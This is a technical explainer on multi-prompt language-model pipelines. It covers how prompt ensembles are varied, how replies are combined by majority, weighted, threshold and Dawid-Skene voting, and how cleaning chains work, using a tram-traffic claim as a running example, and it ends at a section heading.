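# Multi-prompt ensembles and cleaning chains: how they are built, how reliable they are and what they cost

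## What a multi-prompt pipeline is

A multi-prompt pipeline is a program that sends a language model many requests about the same case, combines the replies into one decision, and passes that decision through further requests that check, correct or reformat it. People build such pipelines when a single reply is not reliable enough to act on, for instance when a model sorts thousands of documents and nobody reads each result. A pipeline costs several times as much as a single request. Whether the extra requests are worth the money depends on how often the replies are wrong at the same time, and on whether the later requests fix more errors than they introduce.

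### Prompts, calls and tokens

A prompt is the text that goes into a model. It usually holds more than the user's message, such as the developer's instructions or a document to work on. A call is one request to the model, together with the text it returns. In a pipeline, ordinary code does what a person does with a chatbot, which is to write each message and decide what to do with the reply. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) refers to this code as the harness. The harness builds the prompts, processes the answers and keeps track of what has happened so far. A call carries over nothing from earlier calls by itself, so the harness has to put any earlier information the call needs into its prompt.

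Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and providers charge by the token. For the Claude models, a token is about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*.

A model writes its reply one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one of them. This draw is called sampling, and it is the main reason the same prompt can give different answers. If a model gives "supported" a probability of 70 percent and "unsupported" 30 percent, about three calls in ten will return "unsupported". A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At high values the software picks less likely tokens more often, and at zero it always picks the most probable one.

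In practice, even temperature zero does not guarantee identical replies. Researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines sent the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The texts differed because computers round every sum, and adding the same numbers in a different order can therefore change the last digits. A busy server processes more requests together than a quiet one, and the size of the group changes the order of the additions. Occasionally, the tiny difference in the result changes which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. When the researchers used software that fixes the order, all 1,000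 texts were the same.

Many current models do not let the user set the temperature. Claude Opus 5 rejects any value other than the default, according to Anthropic's migration guide, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* rules out the setting for GPT-6 Astra. Code that sets a temperature can also fail on Claude Haiku 5.5, a model tuned for high-volume work, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* for October 2026. A designer who wants nine different answers from such a model must rely on the variation the default setting produces or write different prompts.

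### The running example

A system that decides whether a document supports a claim might be given a city's transport report and the claim "The new tram line reduced car traffic in the centre." According to one passage, traffic fell 8 percent in the year after the line opened. Another passage, twenty pages later, attributes the fall to a new parking charge. The right verdict is therefore "unsupported", but a hasty reader will miss this.

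The harness sends one model the same question in nine prompts, in parallel. The prompts differ in wording or construction, and no call receives another call's output. A set of different prompts about the same case is called a prompt ensemble. Sending one prompt nine times and relying on sampling for variety is called resampling. Each of the nine calls returns a verdict, the quotations it is based on, and a short explanation.

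Next, the harness counts the verdicts. Any procedure that turns many outputs into one decision is an aggregation rule. This pipeline uses the simplest, the plurality vote, in which the most frequent answer wins. With nine votes and two possible verdicts, there can be no tie. The system also has to deliver quotations and an explanation, which the vote doesn't settle, so the harness picks one output from the winning side, such as the first on the list, and sends it on.

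Three cleaning prompts then work on the chosen output in turn. The first compares its quotations with the document and corrects any that do not match. The second removes statements in the explanation that the document does not bear out. The third puts what remains into a fixed format that another program can read. A cleaning prompt, in general, is a later call that receives an existing output and checks, corrects, trims or reformats it. Calls in sequence, each using the output of the one before, make a chain. (A verifier does something narrower: it accepts or rejects an output and leaves the text alone.)

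That makes twelve calls. The nine can run at the same time, but the three have to run one after another, so the latency, the time from the request to the final answer, is about the length of four calls.

The two halves deal with different kinds of fault. The parallel half averages out accidental errors. One call may stop at the 8 percent figure and miss the parking charge, but if most of the others catch it, the vote corrects the error. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) hypothesized that voting works because correct reasoning tends to converge on one answer while mistakes scatter over many. That helps with arithmetic, where the number of possible wrong answers is unlimited, but when there are only two verdicts, every mistaken call adds a vote to the same wrong answer. Voting also doesn't help when the report's layout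 makes most calls miss the same passage. The tendency of different calls to be wrong on the same cases is called error correlation, and it limits what voting can do.

The chained half removes defects in the chosen output that the vote can't catch. The harness compares only verdicts, so all nine calls may agree on "unsupported" while the chosen output misquotes the fall in traffic as 18 percent. A cleaning prompt works on the text itself, but it is another model call that can make errors, and it can damage an output that was already correct.

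### Designs that look similar

A single long reasoning call also works in steps, but inside one reply. Early users got this by asking for it. OpenAI's developer guide *Techniques to improve reliability* (2022) describes a puzzle from the board game Clue that a GPT-3-generation model got wrong when asked directly, but right when the prompt also told it to go through the clues one by one, combine the relevant ones and then answer. Current models often reason this way without any instruction. Claude Opus 5 thinks before it answers by default and checks its own work unasked. Anthropic advises developers to delete old self-check instructions because they now cause excessive checking. Some of what a cleaning prompt is meant to do may therefore already happen inside each of the nine calls.

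In a single call, each token builds on the ones before it, so an early mistake in the reasoning can affect everything after it, whereas nine separate calls each start fresh from the document. The distinction between one call and several is less sharp than it used to be. For example, OpenAI offers a "pro mode" for GPT-5.6 that puts more model work into a difficult request and returns one final answer, so what looks like one call to a developer may use far more computing than an ordinary one.

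An ensemble of different models sends the case to several systems with different training. In the running example, all nine prompts go to the same model, so anything it has learned wrongly is present in every vote. Wang and colleagues called voting within one model a "self-ensemble". Mixing models does not guarantee better results. In their tests, ensembles of several models did much worse than repeated samples from a single one.

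In debate, the members read one another's answers and respond to them. Verification, search and debate all appear in the Factored Cognition Primer, a 2022 tutorial on composing model calls that *Iterated Decomposition* (2023) describes in its survey of early tools. A member that missed the parking charge can find it in another's answer, but members can also adopt a confidently stated mistake. After the first exchange, the answers no longer count as separate readings of the document. The nine calls in the running example remain independent until the vote.

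### Early history

Chaining came first. In *AI Chains*, Wu, Terry and Cai (2021) split a task into small steps, each a separate run of the same model, and fed the output of one step into the next. They took the idea from crowdsourcing, which had long divided large jobs among many workers and had the same known problem of errors cascading into later stages. They split the work partly because a model writing a long text builds on its own earlier mistakes. Their main example turned blunt feedback on a talk into a friendly review. One step listed the speaker's problems, the next suggested remedies for each problem separately, and the last wrote the paragraph. Each kind of step had its own default temperature, 0.7 for brainstorming and zero for sorting things into categories. Users can't set the temperature on many of today's models.

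In one study, 20 participants each did a task twice, once with a chain and once with a plain prompt box on the same model. The chain gave the better result about 82 percent of the time. But participants could edit the intermediate outputs as they went, so the figure is evidence for supervised chains, whereas the three cleaning prompts in the running example run without supervision.

Voting followed in March 2022, when Wang and colleagues introduced a method they named self-consistency. They sampled 40 answers to each question, each with its reasoning written out, and took the most frequent answer. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model from 56.5 to 74.4 percent without further training. The method only works if a program can match the answers against one another, so the vote in the running example is on a verdict rather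 than an explanation.

A few months later Dohan, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Language Model Cascades*, gave both ideas a common notation. They treated a composition of model calls as a probabilistic program, one in which some of the variables are texts drawn at random from a model. Write Q for the question, T for a text of reasoning and A for the answer. The probability that the model ends up at a given answer is then

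P(A | Q) = Σ P(A | Q, T) × P(T | Q),

where the sum runs over every possible reasoning text T. Nobody can compute that sum, so self-consistency draws a few dozen pairs of reasoning and answer, and takes the most common answer as an estimate of the most probable one. A verifier enters the same formula as a condition: only reasoning that the verifier accepts counts. The notation also makes a weakness of voting plain. The vote estimates the answer the model favours, which need not be the true one, and where the model leans towards a wrong answer, more samples only make the vote surer to return it.

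Software for building chains, such as the Python library LangChain, appeared the same year. By October 2026 Anthropic offered a beta feature called "dynamic workflows", in which an agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps) can write a program that runs many agents in phases and combines their results.

### Three comparisons

Whether a pipeline has improved anything depends on what its builder compares it with, and a claimed gain should survive three comparisons.

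One baseline is a single call to the same model, and the measured gain depends on how that call generates its answer. Wang and colleagues tested UL2-20B on AQuA, a set of algebra questions. A single randomly sampled answer was right 19.7 percent of the time, an answer built by always taking the most probable token was right 23.6 percent of the time, and a vote over five samples was right 24.9 percent of the time. The vote gains about five percentage points over the first baseline and about one over the second.

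A pipeline also has to beat its own best single prompt. Suppose eight of the nine prompts are right on 70 percent of cases, the ninth is right on 85 percent, and the vote reaches 80. The ensemble has beaten its average member by more than eight points, and the builder would still do better to throw away eight prompts and keep the ninth, at a ninth of the price. (The builder should pick the best prompt on one set of cases and score it on another, since the winner on any one set owes part of its lead to luck.)

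Then there is the equal-budget comparison, in which rival designs may spend the same number of calls, tokens or dollars. Wang and colleagues' results on GSM8K with the model LaMDA-137B show how easily a table can mislead on this point:

| Design | Calls per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt, one answer | 1 | 17.1% |
| Vote over three differently written prompts | 3 | 18.6% |
| Vote over 40 orderings of the examples in the prompt | 40 | 19.2% |
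| Vote over 40 samples from one prompt | 40 | 27.7% |

In the table, resampling beats the three written prompts by nine points, but it used 40 calls to their three, so this is weak evidence that resampling works better than using different prompts. Comparing resampling with the reordered prompts is fairer because both used 40 calls, and resampling is clearly better there too. But the reordered prompts always took the most probable token, which left out the variety that sampling adds, and both designs ran on a model from 2022.

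Calls are also a poor unit of cost when a model reasons before it answers, because providers bill the reasoning as output even when they do not display it. A fair test then has to hold tokens or dollars equal. For the running example, one comparison would be with a single reasoning call that has the same token budget as all twelve calls together. Another would be with a plain vote over twelve answers and no cleaning, which would test whether the last three calls help more by cleaning or by adding votes.

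## Making parallel prompts differ

A vote cannot correct a mistake that most calls share, so the designer of a prompt ensemble wants calls that make mistakes on different cases. This is harder than getting replies that look different. The table lists the main ways to vary the calls, using the claim about the tram line as an example.

| Source of variety | Example |
|---|---|
| Resampling | "Does the report support the claim? Answer 'supported' or 'unsupported'." (sent nine times) |
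| Rewording | "Would a careful reader of this report accept the claim?" |
| Worked examples | The same question after a solved case: "Claim: the new library drew more visitors. Report: visits rose when opening hours grew. Verdict: unsupported." |
| Role | "You are a transport statistician." |
| Strategy | "List every cause the report gives for the fall in traffic, then decide." |
| Order or framing | The claim before the report instead of after it, or "Look for a reason to reject the claim." |
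| Different models | The same question to models from three companies |

### What each source of variety adds

Resampling takes the least work, because the designer writes only one prompt. *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* (Jourlin, 2026) tested it on 500 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require combining several facts. The open model Phi-4 answered 46.2 percent correctly in a single call, 48.2 percent with a vote over three samples and 49.6 percent with five. These gains are smaller than the margin of error of about four points. A weakness of resampling is that every call uses the same wording. If that wording leads the model to the wrong verdict 60 percent of the time, a vote over nine independent samples will be wrong about 73 percent of the time.

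Rewording a prompt can correct a wrong answer like this, but it can also cause one. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, added five kinds of text to mathematics and programming problems, including baking tips and a word-for-word repetition of the problem. They counted a problem as solved if any of 40 attempts succeeded. Suggestions for how to solve the problem helped most, restating it in other words helped less, and baking tips and repetition did not help.

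If each wording gets only a few calls, part of the difference between wordings is sampling noise, so the effect of wording is easy to overestimate. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) describes a way to separate the two by combining every wording with every order of the candidate answers and measuring how much distinct calls agree. Lowering the temperature made a Qwen model's calls more consistent, but the corrected estimate of the effect of wording rose almost fivefold. The usual estimate, which mixes wording with noise, did not show this rise.

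In *Stable LLM Ensemble*, Niimi (2025) varied the worked examples across parallel prompts. Llama-3.1-8B predicted the star ratings of 1,000 restaurant reviews. Each of five calls included a different example review with its rating, and the ensemble returned the median prediction. In one version, Niimi picked the examples at random. In the other, a program sorted the available reviews into five groups by meaning and took the most typical review from each.

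| Examples | Temperature | Average call | Best call | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.8 | 70.7% | 73.5% | 73.5% |
| Random | 1.5 | 66.2% | 72.8% | 71.8% |
| Typical | 0.8 | 70.7% | 73.5% | 71.4% |
| Typical | 1.5 | 61.0% | 75.6% | 76.2% |

Typical examples helped only at the high temperature. The ensemble that used them at that temperature was also the only one to beat its best member, by 0.6 points, even though another member was right just 27.5 percent of the time. Niimi changed the example and the random seed together, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the examples.

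Roles are quick to write but may have little effect on results. Wang, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini 100 attempts at each task in MBPP, a set of basic programming tasks, and again counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. The model solved 82.1 percent of tasks with one repeated prompt and 82.6 percent when the prompts assigned roles such as "innovator" or "mentor". It solved 81.6 percent with lines from the nonsense poem "Jabberwocky", and 89.9 percent with instructions to work in different ways, such as writing the tests first or not changing stored values.

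Designers who do use roles can keep them short. In *More Is Not More* (2026), giving each role a one-sentence occupation widened the range of opinions on all seven models tested, and adding demographic details sometimes narrowed it again. Using more roles widened the range more than describing each role in greater detail. However, a wider range of opinions does not necessarily make the answers more accurate.

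*Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurately prompts with 31 different roles judged which of two stories was more like a third. Individually, specialists such as a postcolonial critic were right slightly less often than everyday characters such as a taxi driver (71.0 against 71.7 percent). But a vote among the specialists was right slightly more often than a vote among the everyday characters (76.0 against 75.3 percent), because the specialists were less likely to be wrong on the same cases. A somewhat weaker prompt can therefore be worth including, although a gap of 0.7 points is only one or two of the 200 cases.

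A bigger change of strategy is to have one call reason in prose and another write a program that computes the answer. Saparkhan, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples*, found that this mixture cut the number of samples needed for voting by a factor of 9.3. Two samples were enough for 78.6 percent of tasks. The method suits problems that a program can solve, so it does not suit the tram claim.

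Changing the order of material is easy, but in the 2022 tests of self-consistency, reordering the worked examples improved results much less than ordinary sampling did. Framing can change the kind of mistake a model makes. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models judge answers to difficult questions against the true answers. A long prompt with grading rules barely changed their accuracy compared with a short one, but it reduced the share of their errors that came from accepting a wrong answer from 81.3 to 52.4 percent. For the tram claim, a designer could mix prompts that make a model more likely to accept the claim with prompts that make it more likely to reject it.

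The evidence on using different models is mixed. Vaugrante and Hagendorff gave three models the same prompt and averaged their ratings. The average bias was 27.9 percent lower than a single judge's for the sentiment of sentences and 18.6 percent lower for their toxicity. Varying the level of detail in the prompt to one model reduced bias less. Each model tended to rate too high or too low, and averaging partly cancelled these tendencies. Vaugrante and Hagendorff did not compare the groups of three models with three calls to the same judge.

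In Jourlin's experiment, by contrast, a vote that pooled eight models with a specially trained small one scored 44.6 percent, below Phi-4's 46.2 percent in a single call, and used about fifty times as much computation. Rosales and Miret (2025), in *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?*, compared voting across three models with voting across three rewordings on yes/no questions. With GPT models, the vote over rewordings scored 1.35 points below its best member on average, and the vote over models 3.73 points below. Rewording did better than mixing models, but on two of the three question sets GPT-4 beat the rewording vote by answering the original question once (80.4 against 77.9 percent, and 74.9 against 69.7).

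### How designers choose a set of prompts

Early systems relied on a few hand-designed prompt formats. In *Ask Me Anything*, Arora and colleagues (2022) noticed that models did better on open questions than on true-or-false ones. They had the model turn each task into open questions, such as "Who went to the park?", and collected several noisy votes from different versions of the prompt. They then combined the votes with a statistical method that accounted for differences in accuracy and for dependence between prompts. With this method, the open model GPT-J-6B matched or beat the much larger GPT-3, given ordinary prompts with a few worked examples, on 15 of 20 benchmarks.

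Later work extended the idea to tasks where answers rarely match word for word. Heineman, Dou and Xu (2024) used multi-prompt minimum Bayes risk decoding for translation, text simplification and code. They collected candidate texts from many prompts and kept the one that scored best, on average, when compared with all the others. In *M-Ped*, Guo and colleagues produced a single text from all the prompts by averaging the probabilities each prompt gave to every possible next token as the model generated each token. This requires access to the model's probabilities. In *PEDAL*, Prabhu (2024) gave each prompt different worked examples and had a model combine the answers. On two benchmarks, this was more accurate than a single most-probable answer and cost less to run than self-consistency.

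Lau, Hu and colleagues, in *Dipper* (2024), automated the choice. Starting from seven reasoning instructions, GPT-4o wrote 200 candidates. The researchers measured each candidate's accuracy, u, on a small set of problems with known answers. Another model converted each prompt into a vector, a list of numbers whose direction represents the prompt's meaning. With the vectors of a chosen set as the rows of a matrix R, the set's diversity is

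V = log det(R Rᵀ).

For two prompts, the determinant is 1 − c², where c is the similarity of their directions: 1 for the same meaning and 0 for unrelated ones. Two near-copies with c = 0.9 score log 0.19, or −1.66, while two prompts with c = 0.5 score log 0.75, or −0.29. To take accuracy into account, Dipper stretches each vector by a factor of exp(αu/2). Each factor enters the determinant twice, so the score of a set becomes

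V + α × (the sum of the prompts' accuracies).

A larger α favours accurate prompts over varied ones. There are about 2.5 billion ways to choose five prompts from 200, so the program does not try them all. It adds one prompt at a time, always the one that raises the score most.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored almost ten points higher with nine prompts chosen this way than with a single call. The method's weakness is that it measures how much the prompts differ in meaning, and prompts with different meanings can still fail on the same problems.

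Selecting prompts also risks overfitting to the cases used to select them. Upravitelev and colleagues searched their 31 roles for the best group of eight, which scored 82.0 percent on the 200 development cases. On 400 new cases, the group scored 70.5 percent, almost the same as the 70.25 percent for all 31 roles.

### Prompts that catch different errors

Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, selected prompts by the errors each one caught. As in the running example, a model read a long text and returned one of two verdicts. The texts were proofs for Olympiad-level problems, written by language models and graded by human experts.

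With ordinary prompts, small open models were only about ten points less accurate than the leading models in the study, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of the gap came from the small models accepting flawed proofs. Sometimes a model repeated the faulty reasoning and approved it, and sometimes it silently supplied a missing argument and approved the repaired proof.

The researchers took 140 incorrect and 60 correct proofs. GPT-5 Mini marked the error in each incorrect proof, using a correct proof and the grading rules as references, and the researchers checked 15 of these annotations themselves. The coding agent Claude Code then wrote and revised prompts for the open model GPT-OSS-120B, aiming for at least one prompt that would lead the model to the error in each incorrect proof. A further model call compared the error GPT-OSS-120B reported with the annotated one, so that a prompt could not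 succeed just by rejecting every proof.

The search produced twelve prompts. One told the model to check the proof's logic step by step, and another told it to look for counterexamples to the lemmas. A third made use of the model's habit of repairing proofs by telling it to attempt a repair and reject the proof if it needed one. Together the prompts caught 137 of the 140 errors according to the paper's main account, or 135 according to its introduction. The strictest prompt caught only 108 on its own. The set also worked well with the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, which found 137 errors, but less well with Qwen3.5-35B, which found 90.

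These prompts also rejected many correct proofs, and the worst prompt rejected 37.3 percent of them. The search rewarded prompts for finding errors in incorrect proofs and didn't penalize them for rejecting correct ones. The "Extreme Skeptic" prompt, for example, told the model to assume that a proof was incorrect and to reject it on any doubt about any step. Written proofs nearly always skip steps that a trained reader can fill in, so a model with these instructions can find something to object to in a sound proof. Rejecting a proof whenever any one prompt rejects it would exclude even more correct proofs. If twelve prompts each wrongly rejected 10 percent of correct proofs, independently, together they would reject 72 percent.

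The researchers therefore ran a second search, starting from the twelve prompts but rewarding balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of incorrect proofs rejected. Claude Code revised the prompts and the rule for combining them over 30 rounds, and the researchers used 400 other proofs to choose among the best versions. The instructions in the new skeptical prompt were to look for "only real flaws, not nitpicks" and to allow small gaps that a reader could easily fill. The final ensemble runs a general grading prompt five times and seven specialized prompts once each, and a proof passes if at least eight of the twelve calls accept it.

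With this ensemble, GPT-OSS-120B wrongly rejected 14 percent of correct proofs on the benchmark IMO-GradingBench, the lowest rate of any system compared, so the second search corrected most of the model's excess strictness. It still wrongly accepted 14 percent of incorrect proofs, compared with 5 percent for GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort. The benchmark's 1,000 proofs include the 200 used in the search, which may slightly inflate the ensemble's results. On another benchmark, ProofBench, the balanced accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B rose from 75.5 to 85.2 percent, and the share of proofs on which three repeated runs gave the same verdict rose from 76.8 to 92.0 percent.

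### Rewording or resampling at the same number of calls

Most of the results so far compare an ensemble with a single call. Few experiments hold the number of calls equal.

| Experiment | Calls | How the answer is chosen | Varied prompts | One prompt repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lau and colleagues, MATH | 7 | Vote | 57.3% | 56.6% |
| Naik and colleagues, proofs | 12 | Threshold vote | More accurate | Less accurate |
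| Wang, Chen and colleagues, MATH | Equal | Vote | No consistent gain | – |
| Wang, Chen and colleagues, MBPP | 100 | Any success counts | 89.9% | 82.1% |

Variety can have only a small effect, as it did in Lau and colleagues' test. Seven samples with no added instruction scored 55.8 percent. Repeating one of seven reasoning instructions seven times scored 56.6 percent on average, and using each of the seven once scored 57.3 percent. About half of the 1.5-point gain therefore came from having a reasoning instruction at all, and the other half from using different ones. Because the 56.6 percent is an average over the seven instructions, repeating the best one might have done as well as using all seven, so variety is more useful to a designer who doesn't know which instruction is best.

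Naik and colleagues compared their ensemble with twelve copies of the best single prompt. They gave the copies an advantage by choosing their voting threshold after seeing the results, but the ensemble was still more accurate, and its verdicts were more stable from run to run. Merging all the instructions into one long prompt and sending it once did no better than an ordinary prompt. But the ensemble came from a long search on graded proofs, so some of its lead may come from better prompts rather than the differences between them.

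Wang, Chen and colleagues explain why the method of choosing the answer matters so much. If a program can test every attempt, as with code, one correct attempt is enough, and varied prompts help by making at least one success more likely. A vote is right only if the correct answer is the most common one. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 45 percent of calls and its most frequent wrong answer in 40 percent. With enough calls, the vote will be right. If varied prompts change these shares to 40 and 42 percent, the vote will be wrong, even though 40 percent of calls still give the right answer.

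None of the voting experiments in the table tests rewording, meaning prompts that say the same thing in different words. The prompts in the first two experiments gave the model different methods. The best equal-budget evidence on rewording comes from tasks where one successful attempt is enough. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, the best form of rephrasing raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate within ten attempts by 8.5 percent relative to repeating the same prompt. Stronger models have less to gain. In a related test that added solution ideas to the prompts and allowed 100 attempts, the success rate rose from 90.9 to 96.3 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 96.3 to 98.2 percent for Qwen2.5-72B, which is ten times larger.

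There is no good evidence that rewording alone beats resampling when a vote decides the answer. Giving the calls different methods has a small advantage in mathematics and a clearer one in checking proofs, though these tests used small models. The tram claim is closer to proof checking than to arithmetic, and no program can test the verdict. A reasonable set of nine calls would repeat one good general prompt several times and use the rest for specific checks, such as listing every cause the report gives for the fall in traffic. The designer should then compare this set with nine copies of the general prompt on claims that people have already checked.

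## Turning many outputs into one decision

After the nine calls about the tram line return, the harness has to combine their outputs into one decision, which can depend on the rule it uses. Suppose the designer sent five general prompts and four prompts with specific checks, and knows how accurate each prompt was on earlier claims that people had checked. Each call also returns a figure for the percentage fall in traffic.

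| Calls | Prompts | Accuracy of each prompt | Verdict | Reported fall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | General | 60% | Supported | 8, 8, 8, 18, 80 |
| 6–9 | Specific checks | 80% | Unsupported | 8, 8, 8, 8 |

The correct verdict is "unsupported", so in this case the majority is wrong.

### Counting and weighting

"Supported" wins the plurality vote by five votes to four. If the prompts also allowed "partly supported", nine votes could tie. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models tied on 11 of 1,000 items from MNLI, a test with three possible answers about whether one sentence follows from another. The designer should set a rule for ties, because otherwise the software may return whichever answer it stored first.

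A threshold rule accepts a claim only if at least k of the n calls accept it. If the designer requires six of nine votes and a claim gets five, the pipeline returns "unsupported".

A weighted vote gives more influence to more accurate prompts. For a prompt that is right with probability p, the best weight when there are two possible verdicts is

w = log(p / (1 − p)),

a result that *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) credits to Nitzan and Paroush. A prompt that is right 60 percent of the time has a weight of 0.405, one that is right 80 percent of the time has 1.386, and one that does no better than a coin toss has zero. "Supported" gets a total of 2.03 and "unsupported" gets 5.54, so the four better prompts outvote the five weaker ones. If all the prompts were equally accurate, the weights would be equal and the rule would be an ordinary majority vote.

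These weights are optimal only if the calls make mistakes independently. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) gives an example from a set of medical questions. A group of GPT models with an average accuracy of 81 percent got the question wrong because almost all of them made the same mistake, while a mixed group with an average accuracy of 72 percent got it right. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents rules that also use the correlations between models' answers, and these outperformed the majority vote in the paper's tests.

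Designers often have no checked claims to measure accuracy against. Dawid-Skene estimation, a method from 1979, estimates each voter's error rates from how the voters disagree over many cases. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) describes a version for yes/no verdicts. The program starts by setting the probability that each claim is supported to the share of calls that accepted it. It treats these probabilities as correct and estimates how often each prompt accepts supported claims and how often it accepts unsupported ones. It then uses these rates to recalculate the probabilities, and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

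Suppose the program finds that the general prompts accept 80 percent of supported claims and 60 percent of unsupported ones, while the specific prompts accept 70 and 10 percent. If half of all claims are supported, the odds that the tram claim is supported are

(0.8 / 0.6)⁵ × (0.3 / 0.9)⁴ ≈ 0.05,

or about one to twenty. Each fraction compares the chance of a vote if the claim is supported with the chance of the same vote if it is not. The method also assumes independent errors, and because it starts from the votes, it can go badly wrong when most prompts share a mistake. It may then conclude that the mistaken prompts are the reliable ones.

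In practice, these refinements may change little. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* compared three rules on the same votes:

| Rule | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid-Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Weighted by accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |

Weighting is worthwhile when some prompts are much better than others, as in the tram example. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that when a designer has some checked cases, it is usually better to keep all the voters and use those cases to correct their scores than to keep only the best voters.

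For numerical answers, the harness can take the mean or the median. The mean of the nine reported falls is 17.1 percent, because one call misread 8 as 18 and another returned 80. The median, the middle value after sorting, is 8, and it stays at 8 as long as at least five of the nine calls return 8. The mean uses every value, which helps when calls make small errors in both directions, as they may when rating quality on a scale. For such ratings, *AGORA* (2026) shows that Dawid-Skene is not always better than the plain mean, even with unlimited data, because it treats each rating as a separate category although the underlying quality is continuous.

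### Setting the threshold by the cost of mistakes

A majority vote treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If the pipeline approves claims for publication, accepting a false one may cost far more than sending a true one back for another look. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, combine the costs with the frequency of each kind of case in one number. For the tram pipeline it would be

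κ = (share of unsupported claims × cost of accepting one) / (share of supported claims × cost of rejecting one).

The best threshold is usually the smallest number of accepting votes that is at least κ times as likely for a supported claim as for an unsupported one. Suppose every call accepts 75 percent of supported claims and 25 percent of unsupported ones, and the calls make their mistakes independently. Each accepting vote then triples the odds that the claim is supported, and each rejecting vote divides them by three. With nine calls, k accepting votes are therefore 3^(2k − 9) times as likely for a supported claim as for an unsupported one. This ratio is 3 for five votes, 27 for six and 243 for seven.

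| Supported claims | Costs | κ | Accepting votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | False rejection costs ten times as much | 0.1 | 4 |
| Half | Equal | 1 | 5 |
| Half | False acceptance costs ten times as much | 10 | 6 |
| One in ten | False acceptance costs ten times as much | 90 | 7 |

Li and Hai tested this approach with 174,384 votes from 28 models on four tasks, including deciding whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. They estimated error rates on half of the cases, chose thresholds for values of κ between 0.25 and 4, and measured the loss from mistakes on the other half. Majority voting had an average loss of 60.25 on their scale. Choosing the threshold according to the loss from each kind of mistake, assuming independent errors, reduced the average to 52.50, and accounting for error correlation reduced it to 50.77. More than four-fifths of the improvement therefore came from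 the first step, which requires only error rates and a rough estimate of how bad each mistake is. The models answered in a single word with reasoning turned off, so the best thresholds may be different for models that reason first.

Correlated errors can also make a unanimous vote weaker evidence than a nearly unanimous one. Li and Hai calculated an example with nine voters who each accept 75 percent of good cases and 25 percent of bad ones, but whose errors are more strongly correlated on bad cases. Nine approvals out of nine are then weaker evidence than eight out of nine, because the voters tend to wrongly accept a bad case together, while on a good case one voter often makes a stray mistake. The example is theoretical, and the average correlations that Li and Hai measured between open models from different families were almost the same for good cases (0.58) and bad ones (0.60). They did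 differ for particular pairs of models, so a designer with checked cases should measure the correlations separately for good and bad cases before treating a unanimous vote as the safest kind.

### When correct answers do not match

All these rules require software that can detect when two answers are the same. Two correct programs may have few lines in common, and two good explanations may use different words. If a plain vote compares such texts directly, the votes for the correct answer are spread over many versions, which is called answer fragmentation. Suppose 60 percent of calls return a correct program, but in six equally common versions, and 15 percent return the same wrong program. Each correct version gets 10 percent of the votes, so the wrong program wins.

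Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DIANOIA*, compared a single answer from a Qwen model with a vote over five:

| Test | Questions | One answer | Vote over five | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,319 | 83.6% | 86.4% | +2.8 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 500 | 76.0% | 78.0% | +2.0 |
| BFCL-SP (calls to software functions) | 400 | 81.8% | 82.3% | +0.5 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 30 | 70.0% | 56.7% | −13.3 |

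Yang and colleagues attribute the small gains on MBPP and BFCL-SP to fragmentation. Fragmentation cannot explain the loss on AIME-2025, because every answer there is a whole number, so correct answers always match. Yang and colleagues attribute that loss to the model's low success rate on the hardest problems, but a low success rate harms a vote only when the wrong answers match. The loss was four of 30 problems, too few to show that voting generally hurts performance on competition mathematics.

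The number of calls a vote needs depends on how far the most common answer is ahead of the others. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) gives a lower limit on the chance that N independent calls pick the model's most likely answer:

1 − Σ e^(−N(√p₁ − √pₖ)²).

Here p₁ is the probability of the most likely answer, pₖ is the probability of another answer, and the sum runs over all the other answers. For three answers with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent, 100 calls pick the first at least 92 percent of the time. With nine calls, the formula gives no guarantee. Fragmentation brings p₁ closer to the other probabilities, which makes a clear result harder to reach.

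One remedy is to group equivalent outputs before counting them. For code, the harness can run all the programs on the same inputs and group those with identical results. For prose, it can convert each text into a vector and merge texts whose vectors point in nearly the same direction. The designer has to choose how similar texts must be to merge, which is risky for the tram claim. "Traffic fell after the tram line opened" and "traffic fell because the tram line opened" could be merged because they are worded almost identically, even though the verdict depends on the difference between them.

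### Letting a model choose

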